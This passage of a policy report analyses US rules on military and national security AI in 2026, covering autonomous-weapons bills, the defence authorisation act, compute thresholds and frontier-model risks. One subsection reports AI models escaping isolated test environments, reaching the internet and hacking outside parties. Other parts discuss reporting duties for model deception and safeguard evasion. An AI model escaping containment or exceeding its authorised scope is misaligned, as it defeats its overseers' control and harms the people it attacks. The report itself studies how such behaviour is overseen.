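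Senator Adam Schiff of California stayed closer to the directive but proposed stricter rules. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritise or attack targets. A named commander would have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force" and would be accountable for each attack or class of attacks. The officials who now review autonomous weapons before development would have to verify that the design allowed this.

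Schiff's bill would also bar an uncrewed weapon that lost its radio link, as it might under jamming, from selecting and attacking anything a human operator had not already chosen. The Army munition that searches for missile launchers on its own would have to stop searching whenever an enemy jammed it, which is when the Army would most want it to continue. This is the clearest conflict between the bill and current Pentagon policy, since the 2023 directive allows such a weapon if it passes its reviews.

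His bill would require AI in these weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles and 2022 responsible-AI strategy "as in effect on January 1, 2025". Hegseth could revise both documents for other purposes, but the weapons would still have to meet the old versions.

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced another bill, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the most influential bill on 8 June. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and two days later its Republican majority accepted most of the bill into the committee's draft of the 2027 act. The draft also includes substantial parts of the Kelly and Subramanyam bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous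 Weapons Rules* (2026).

### The House and Senate texts for 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 4 June, a day before Trump signed NSPM-11, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House and Senate took very different approaches to autonomous weapons.

| | House | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
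| Human judgement | The Pentagon must update its policy within a year and preserve human command responsibility | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" becomes a legal duty, with specific design requirements |
| Nuclear launch | No ban reported | AI may not make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |
| Domestic monitoring | No limits reported | Some protection, less specific than in other Democratic bills |
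| Incident repository | Unclear | A record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Waivers of the senior reviews | None reported | Not directly addressed |

"None reported" means that Basumallik and colleagues describe no such provision in the House text. They summarise the bill only briefly, so the House text may include provisions they leave out. They also mention provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, but do not say whether these are in the House text, the Senate text or both.

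The House text would let the Pentagon decide most of the new policy's content, but would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. This requirement applies to "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, so it would probably include targeting software that the directive's senior reviews do not cover. It would also fill a gap in Trump's NSPM-11, which does not say who is responsible when a system fails. The House text would probably prevent the Pentagon from cancelling its policy on autonomous weapons altogether, because it requires the Pentagon to update that policy. But it would still let Hegseth drop the two senior reviews.

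The Senate committee would write those reviews into law and say more about what "appropriate" human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop its actions, and take manual control if it fails. The system would need to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that it works against adversaries who adapt, although the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

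Read strictly, the supervision requirement goes well beyond the 2023 directive, which also allows autonomous weapons that no operator supervises. A munition that flew out of radio range might not meet the Senate's standard, which would have much the same effect as Schiff's jamming rule. The Pentagon would probably argue that a commander supervises such a weapon by setting its area and time limit before launch. Since the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, most members probably did not mean to ban weapons of this kind, but Congress should make clear in the final text whether they are allowed.

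The nuclear clause would bar AI from making the decision to launch, but the president could still have only a few minutes to respond to a false missile warning from an AI system. The 2024 framework went further, requiring a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decision. The clause also omits Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. Still, it would be a firm prohibition, and it has had some Republican support since 2023, when Representative Ken Buck joined three Democrats in proposing it.

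The least certain part of the Senate text is its effect on waivers, which it does not mention. A deputy secretary can waive a review that exists only in a directive, but would normally need Congress's permission to waive one required by statute. The Senate text would therefore seem to end the waivers. Pentagon lawyers could reply that Congress accepted them as recently as last year, when it required notice of each one in section 1061. The negotiators could settle this by adding a sentence that allows waivers for a fixed period.

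### Reporting by AI companies

Section 1634 of the Senate committee's draft proposed the most demanding rule for AI companies in any of these texts. It would apply to contractors whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million and who had either spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years or used a model from a company that had.

These contractors would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access to their models and guard against theft. They would also have to report "materially concerning model behavior", which includes evading safeguards, deception and unauthorised autonomous action. Every 90 days they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

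If a large developer with a $200 million agreement found in testing that its newest model had copied itself to an outside server, and this posed an acute national security risk, the company would have 72 hours from learning of it to notify the Pentagon. The Pentagon would pass the notice to the NSA's AI Security Center and others. The House and Senate armed services committees would receive a summary within seven days of the Pentagon receiving the notice, but the public would probably not be told. A developer with $90 million in contracts would have no duty under this section.

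Much of section 1634's wording matches Gillibrand's definition of an incident. The section leaves out some of her examples of concerning behaviour, including capabilities related to chemical and biological weapons and the automated development of more powerful AI, though the committee included a separate section on biosecurity requirements for AI models that the Pentagon buys.

Section 1634 clearly passes the cancellation test because it binds companies through their contracts and does not refer to the directive. However, no one would have to report until the Pentagon issued regulations, which would be due 180 days after enactment.

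### Should the directive become law?

The first argument for codifying the directive is that the executive can easily drop its own rules, as Trump did with the 2024 framework. If Congress wrote the two senior reviews into law, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

A statute would also make it unlawful to skip the reviews without permission, so AI vendors' contracts that allow "any lawful use" would no longer permit skipping them. This seems to be the strongest argument for codification, because it would give every vendor a version of the limit that Anthropic tried to negotiate alone. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues more broadly that the 2027 act should require the Pentagon to protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops these systems.

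Opponents can argue that a drafting mistake is harder to correct in a statute than in a directive. Schiff's bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the Pentagon's directive says "select and engage". Because of the "or", a missile that homes in on a target its pilot has picked could count as autonomous, since it engages without further help. Gillibrand avoided this by listing such missiles as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon could correct such a mistake in a directive within weeks, but a correction to a statute might have to wait for the next NDAA.

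Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting the Pentagon keep some power to depart from the rules, and having the rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to reconsider them. Letting the Pentagon keep some flexibility is sensible. The expiry date is riskier than it sounds, because an unrelated dispute could let the limits lapse. The worry that the rules will become obsolete also seems overstated for the core of the directive, since the Pentagon kept its basic approach when it revised the text in 2023, after more than ten years of major technological change.

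Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons may also object to a law that sets out how to approve them. The Arms Control Association describes the committee as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon can already approve these weapons under its own rules, so campaigners would lose little if those rules were written into law, except the hope of a stricter first law.

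It seems better for Congress to put the weapon's definition, the two reviews and a time-limited waiver into law, and to leave testing methods to the directive. The definition has to be in the statute because the Pentagon could otherwise narrow the duty by redefining the weapon. How far presidents would accept such limits on military operations is a separate question.

### Where the 2027 bill stands

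The House passed its version of the NDAA in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Carter, 2026, *Mike Rogers backs House NDAA as Ndaa passes 216-212*). The Senate committee reported its bill in June, but the full Senate never voted on it. Democrats objected to the overall level of defence spending and to the conflict with Iran, neither of which has much to do with AI.

Committee staff began reconciling the two versions in September anyway. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers for the Congress that meets in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, still described enactment as likely once negotiators removed or changed various partisan House provisions. But Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. Trump vetoed the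 2021 act in his first term, and Congress overrode the veto.

By early December the bill was in final negotiations, and party leaders were reportedly considering merging it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Current funding runs out on 11 December. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Senate committee, as expecting the defence bill and defence spending to "get resolved at the same time".

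The autonomous weapons provisions are not on Holland & Knight's list of major issues for the negotiators, which may help them survive or may make them easy to drop. Two related AI issues are more likely to be disputed. The Senate draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, while Hegseth wants legislation for his own Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support for Hegseth's command in the bill. Basumallik and colleagues also expected that some members might again try to use the NDAA to override state AI laws, an idea that Congress dropped shortly before it passed the 2026 act.

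If the bill fails, the provisions in the earlier acts remain law, but the House and Senate texts expire with this Congress in early January. The Democrats who wrote most of the Senate language would then be in the majority and could start again with a stricter version. They would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

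## Why do the rules cover the use of AI and not its training or computing power?

Most of the government's rules for its own military and intelligence AI apply when someone uses a system for a particular purpose. Few apply when someone trains a model, and no public rule limits how much computing power an agency may use for training.

A *use rule* sets what an agency may do with an AI system. For example, Homeland Security bans relying solely on AI output for an arrest. A *development rule* sets what developers must do while building a model, such as reporting a large training run or guarding the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model.

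In the main documents, officials have consistently chosen to regulate how AI is used. The 2024 framework listed prohibited and high-impact uses. In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered a policy on the "governance of AI use in national security systems". Hegseth's contracts permit "any lawful use", and Congress told the Pentagon to base how closely it assesses a model on the risk of the model's final use.

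### Where the rules do reach development

Directive 3000.09 is the clearest exception, because it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development. But the review depends on the kind of weapon the military is building. A team could train a very large image-recognition model without this approval, and would need it only before starting formal development of a munition that used the model to pick its own targets.

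NSPM-11's one limit on development is that its bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance apply to developing AI as well as using it. An agency that trained a model for censorship would therefore break the rule even if it never used the model. The limit depends on the agency's purpose, so it does not restrict the size of a model trained for a lawful purpose.

The other exceptions are mostly about security. NSPM-11 defines AI security as protection "from design through deployment", so the baseline security practices that Trump ordered could cover a model still in training. Once the Pentagon has written its security standards, Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA will extend them to contractors that develop AI.

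Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a bill that would go further by regulating AI development. It resembles section 1634 of the Senate committee's draft NDAA. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that large AI contractors would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, and report any material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days. Congress has not passed the bill, and it would apply only to contractors.

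### Why officials regulate use

The simplest reason is that agencies mostly buy models that others have trained. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. By the time a model reaches the department, its developer has usually finished the expensive part of the training. That leaves the Pentagon to decide whether to accept the model and what staff may do with it.

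Those questions are enough to occupy most officials. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He said about 80,000 people across the whole department had been using AI before the platform.

The fact that the government buys AI from companies does not fully explain why its rules leave out training and computing power, because a buyer can set conditions on how a supplier works. The government already bars vendors from training their commercial models on its data, for example. The administration has been reluctant to do more. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September, when the White House released an executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies, the vice president praised its preference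 for working with those companies over regulating them. Stanley wants to "harness" the American companies' commercial lead and has called a slowdown in AI development "unilateral disarmament".

Military law also focuses on use. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and take precautions to spare civilians, whether they attack with artillery or software. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires states to review new weapons during development. But reviewers must determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful. Military lawyers have long experience with that question and probably very little with how developers train language models.

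Officials also rank risk by use case, as OMB does for civilian agencies, so they can focus on the riskiest uses. But a model with no assigned use has no risk ranking, however capable it is.

Finally, the same officials want the government to have more computing power. The computing roadmap that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 is meant to give every part of the national security enterprise "adequate access to advanced computing resources". It is supposed to include high-security AI computing facilities and a test range. Trump did not ask for a record of what agencies train in those facilities.

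The intelligence agencies have been short of chips too. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* reports that the White House has approved a classified request for $9 billion to buy chips and supercomputers for the NSA and CIA, citing officials' accounts in The Information and The New York Times. Officials trying to end this shortage have little reason to write rules that restrict computing power.

### The reporting duty that ended in January 2025

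The federal government briefly had a rule on AI development based on computing power. In his executive order of October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on any model they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

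Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they secured them, and how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities. A separate duty covered very large computing clusters, meaning linked machines in one data centre that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. The order did not ban any training run or require companies to get permission for one.

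A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, but 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days. In 2023, outside estimates put the largest known models below this threshold, so Biden was mainly preparing for the next generation of models.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The duty ended with the order because Biden had created it under a general law, the Defense Production Act, and Congress had never written the threshold into statute. A president could still use that act to restore the duty.

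No federal rule with the same trigger appears to have replaced it. Testing under Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. California's frontier AI law uses the same number.

### Could the government become a large developer itself?

Biden's order targeted companies because agencies were not training models of that size. That could change under NSPM-11, which lets agencies develop their own AI where commercial products are unsuitable. It also directs the Energy Department to develop AI capabilities for national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for applying AI to scientific research.

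The Pentagon has asked for the computing power to do much more. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. Other reports give lower figures because they describe parts of the request. *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, divides the total into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and AI chips, $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for related equipment. American reports confirm the largest and smallest figures.

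The $29.5 billion is for the "AI Arsenal" initiative, which a Pentagon official described to DefenseScoop as an investment in "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". FedScoop reported that the department wants to centralise supercomputing for all the armed forces. The $4.2 billion is for a budget line called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* interprets "sovereign" to mean that the government would own and control the equipment instead of renting it from cloud companies.

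If an installed chip cost $50,000, a tenth of the $29.5 billion would buy 59,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 20 days. The request would therefore give the Pentagon the means to train its own models. It does not prove that the Pentagon plans to do so, because the department might use most of its chips to run commercial models, which also takes a great deal of computing power.

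The $46 billion looks unlikely to arrive soon. It is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. In July, House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defence in their version, and the Senate did not vote on a version before the midterm elections, according to Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*.

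The Senate's Republican appropriators then put nearly $69 billion of the administration's reconciliation requests into their regular defence spending bill. MeriTalk's list of the bill's priorities includes drones, missile defence and munitions, but not the AI infrastructure. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to funding long-term needs with one-time money. It noted that almost a year after Congress passed the previous year's reconciliation funds, the Pentagon had committed only half of them.

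Senate majority leader John Thune still called the package an "open question" on 18 November, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). By early December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described reconciliation as apparently at a dead end. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

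The Pentagon could still get some of the computing power through ordinary spending bills. But NSPM-11 came with no money of its own, and Trump made its test range depend on funding from Congress. Adam Lackey points out in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) that the emergency budget request that followed in June had no dedicated money for the AI software the memorandum calls for. His company sells such software to the military, but his description of the request does not depend on that financial interest.

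### A classified training run

Suppose a Pentagon research office has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations on government-owned chips in a classified data centre. The weights are on a server there. The office hopes intelligence analysts and military planners will eventually use the model, but it has not deployed the model.

| Instrument | What the training run triggers |
|---|---|
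| 2023 reporting duty | Nothing. Trump revoked it, and it applied to companies |
| OMB's M-25-21 | Nothing. The classified data centre is a national security system |
| NSPM-11 | The ban on developing AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance applies. The testing duty concerns AI that agencies adopt |
| Policy due under NSPM-11 | Probably nothing, since Trump asked for a policy on use |
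| Security rules for national security systems | They apply in full, and the office must include the system in its annual inventory |
| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing, unless the office is developing an autonomous weapon |
| Ethical principles of 2020 | They apply, but nobody has to approve the run |
| Software instruction of September 2026 | Little or nothing. It exempts research until operational use or purchase |
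| 2026 NDAA, section 1533 | No required assessment, because the system is only for research |
| 2026 NDAA, section 1513 | Nothing, because the office is not a contractor |
| State frontier laws | Nothing, because states cannot directly regulate a federal agency |

The office would have to protect the data centre and train the model for a lawful purpose. At least under the public rules, it would not have to tell anyone outside its chain of command that it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The security inventory would list the computer system but might not record what the office had trained on it. Members of Congress might know that they had paid for the chips. The classified annex to NSPM-11 could contain a stricter rule that outsiders cannot see.

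The public would probably learn nothing either. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has become the Super Intelligence Office, and that experts have urged the department to publish the kind of information the old office supplied.

The answers change somewhat if the office hires a company to train the model. Section 1513's security standards would apply to the company once the Pentagon wrote them into its purchasing rules, and California's law might cover the company as a developer. If Biden's order were still in force, it would probably require the company to report the training run. Fewer requirements would therefore apply if the government trained the model itself.

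Most of the use rules would begin to apply when the office gave the model to analysts or planners. It is less clear whether they would apply during a trial. If ten analysts tried the model on real intelligence for three months, the office could call this a test and exclude the model from the assessment that section 1533 requires. It could also argue that it had not yet "adopted" the model under NSPM-11. Neither text specifies how long a trial can last before it counts as use.

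### Is it enough to regulate use?

The best defence of rules on use is that harm usually depends on what people do with a model. A model does not affect who is targeted or put on a watchlist until someone uses it, and the officials who deploy it will know much more about the task than its developers did. Rules on training would also have to cover many models that turn out to be harmless or work poorly.

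Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date quickly. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2026, below Biden's threshold of 10^26. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, to get many of the larger model's abilities with much less computing. NSPM-11 asks agencies to help companies prevent rivals from doing this to American models. A Pentagon office could also start from an open-source model and add a modest amount of its own training, using far fewer than 10^26 operations.

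These are good reasons not to treat computing power as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons to have no reporting duty at all. Officials can use a threshold simply to decide when to ask questions, and Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update its threshold as technology changed.

Some dangers also arise before a model is deployed. A spy who copies a model's weights gets its abilities even if the Pentagon never deployed it. A model with access to other computers could do damage during testing. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would require a report to the Pentagon if a contractor's model evaded its safeguards, but it sets no such requirement for models that the department trained itself. The Senate committee's proposed repository of AI incidents might fill part of that gap.

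A classified data centre may be one of the safest places to train a model, because guards, vetted staff and isolated networks make theft and accidents less likely. This is a fair defence of the present rules while the model stays there. But Trump also ordered agencies to set up exchanges for sharing models across separate secure networks, and to make the AI they develop available for several missions where possible. A model trained for one office could soon reach many others, whose staff might know little about its training data or how it behaved in early tests. Outside researchers, who often find faults in commercial models after release, would have no access to it.

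The government should probably still rely mainly on rules about use, since most foreseeable harm from military AI comes from particular decisions. With little added burden, it could also require an office to notify a senior official before any very large training run and to test the model before it leaves the facility where the office trained it. Giving notice would not slow the run, so Stanley's objection to "unilateral disarmament" would not apply to it. Testing would take longer, but the agencies that receive the model would need most of the results anyway.

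The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee could propose both measures in the report it must send Congress by 31 January. The committee's forecast must cover infrastructure needs, so its scope includes large training runs on the government's own chips.

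## Do the rules address the gravest risks of frontier models?

Most national security rules on AI apply to systems that agencies buy, build or use. But some of the worst harm from a frontier model could begin with a private customer or inside the developer's own laboratory, where the government mostly depends on companies to cooperate.

Incidents and test results in 2026 drew attention to four grave risks of frontier models: help in making biological or chemical weapons, autonomous cyberattack, models acting outside their authorised scope, and theft of model weights. A rule addresses one of these risks if it requires someone to test the model, report a problem or stop.

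### Help with biological or chemical weapons

In September, Anthropic reported shutting down several possible efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anthropic could do this partly because it runs Claude itself. Developers have much less insight into open-weight models, which people can download, run on their own machines and strip of safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

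In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published results from DualChem, a test of chemical risks. It developed the test with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. About 30 frontier models got roughly half of them right, and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's research lead had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

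"Uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do, is a more useful measure of danger than a test score. A model that scores 67% adds little if a novice could find the same answers in a textbook. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled. NIST asked for public comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as recently as 24 November.

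No national security rule would have required Anthropic to look for, report or stop this misuse. NSM-25 had directed agencies to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats, but President Trump repealed it, and the executive order on frontier models he issued three days before the repeal covers only cyber abilities. Federal criminal law forbids making biological weapons, but it targets people who make them or knowingly help, and a company may not know what its model has contributed.

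### Autonomous cyberattack

Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company previewed in April, proved very good at finding flaws in computer code that an attacker could use to break into sensitive systems. Klare writes that Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to the model. Experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar tools or would have them before long.

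Mythos was part of the reason Trump signed the order of 2 June, and he has done more about cyberattacks than about any other risk. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he told agencies to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. He also ordered a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies could find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

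The emphasis on repairs makes sense. If several developers will soon have similar models, delaying one model helps only briefly, but repairing a software flaw has a lasting benefit. This approach would work less well for biological weapons, because vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software patches.

The government's most forceful reported action against a model that year relied on export law rather than the June order. On 12 June, the commerce secretary told Anthropic that two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were subject to export controls outside the United States and for foreigners inside it. Anthropic then switched off both models worldwide while it discussed how to restore access, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis from Shanghai that draws on American news reports. Export law therefore gave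 the government a way to force a halt. But it restricts foreign access, so it would be a poor tool against a model that was dangerous mainly when Americans used it.

### Models acting outside their authorised scope

In July, some of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from testing in what the company called "a highly isolated environment", reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the models were trying to satisfy their testing goal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

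The developers were running these tests, so rules that take effect when an agency adopts a model did not apply. A company could have lent the same model to government testers under the June order, but the order gave no one the power to inspect the company's test environment. Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction applies much more readily to a criminal gang than to a company whose agents escaped by mistake, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent.

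The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October come closest to a rule for such cases. According to ExecutiveGov, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. OpenAI would have had good reason to follow these steps in July. But the guidance sets no penalty for developers that ignore them.

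Ordinary tests can also miss this kind of behaviour. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking would pass the agent even if it made a huge mistake along the way. He told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

### Theft of model weights

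On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the claim came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for reaching level 3, designed to stop organised criminals and insiders. If the report is accurate, a foreign intelligence service could probably get past the security around some of the world's most advanced models.

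Theft also makes the other risks harder to manage. A thief could remove a model's safeguards, and the developer could no longer detect misuse or cut off the thief's access.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese companies had used another method, large-scale distillation, to copy the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation requires a model's answers but not its weights, so better data centre security would not stop it.

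Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA is the strongest rule on theft of model weights, but it will bind only Pentagon contractors, and only after the department writes the standards into its purchasing rules. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships could include help with vetting staff, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres. Neither text expressly requires a company to report the theft of its weights, though other rules on cyber incidents at defence contractors might apply in some cases.

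### Which rules require a test, a report or a halt?

| Instrument | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Acting outside authorised scope | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing | Nothing; it excludes cyber capabilities | Autonomous weapons must stay within set limits, stop or ask | Cyber and anti-tamper protections for weapons |
| 2026 NDAA, section 1513 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Security standards for contractors, once the Pentagon adopts them |
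| 2026 NDAA, section 1533 | Depends on the Pentagon's test method | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | The method must cover security |
| NSPM-11 | Nothing specific | No tests of what private users could do | Agencies' own AI must be controllable | Baseline practices for agencies; help for willing companies |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing | Voluntary tests before release | Nothing specific | Protection for models lent to testers |
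| White House accord of September 2026 | Companies monitor their own models | Companies monitor their own models | Companies monitor their own models | Not on the list of controls |
| Incident practices of October 2026 | Nothing | Only if an agent attacks without instruction | Advice to shut down, contain and notify | Nothing |
| Senate draft, section 1634 (not law) | Left out | Reports of concerning behaviour | Reports, within 72 hours if the risk is acute | Reports on how companies prevent theft |

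Of the rules covered here, only Directive 3000.09 requires officials to approve a system before anyone fields it, and it applies to weapons. For other AI, an agency can refuse to adopt a model that fails its tests. That keeps the model off a military network, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else.

The government has done least about biological and chemical weapons, which is hard to justify given the size of the danger. The most likely explanation is that Trump signed the June order in response to Mythos, a cyber tool. The classified annex to NSPM-11 and the joint risk strategy could contain stricter rules, but outsiders haven't seen either document.

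### How a model reaches government testers

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that is unusually good at hacking and also gives unusually good answers about dangerous viruses.

The developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's cyber abilities with a threshold from the classified tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "trusted partners", which the government helps choose and which might include companies that run power grids or banks. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days.

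Officials can share their findings with the developer, but Trump did not specify what should happen if the findings are alarming. He ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The developer could therefore release a model the day after receiving a warning, or skip the process entirely.

The model's knowledge of viruses would come up only if the developer or a tester raised it. The developer could offer the model to CAISSI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, which did such testing under Biden. The Energy Department, whose laboratories have the most expertise in nuclear weapons, is not among the agencies Trump named to design the new tests. It may still run classified tests under its general authority, but its public assignment to do so ended with NSM-25.

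Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, also welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

The system is probably less voluntary in practice than on paper. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Companies that want government contracts have a reason to take part. Anthropic's experience with export controls and the supply chain designation gives them another, since an administration that cannot order a test could still use measures like these against a company that refuses one.

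### What have the tests shown?

The public knows very little about the results. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would use it. According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish findings or even confirm that a review took place.

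On 9 September, a coalition that included both Public Citizen and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but argued that sharing the standards with only the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four agencies for the details. A White House spokesperson answered that even unclassified information is not something "we are going to broadcast", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

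The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores less trustworthy. Releasing a classified cyber test could also teach attackers something. But neither reason justifies hiding which companies take part or what officials do with a bad result.

The government has published some work on particular models. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a joint study of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares how well Kimi K3 and other models turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The study is useful because anyone can download Kimi K3. No results have been published from the new review of Astra, an American model.

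CAISSI's output has since shrunk. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. By August, members of Congress were asking why its reports on how safely AI systems performed had stopped. The claim that it had stopped publishing research seems too broad, since CAISSI helped write the October incident practices and published the draft on uplift after the article appeared. However, such guidance explains how companies should test and gives the public no information on how any American model performed. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

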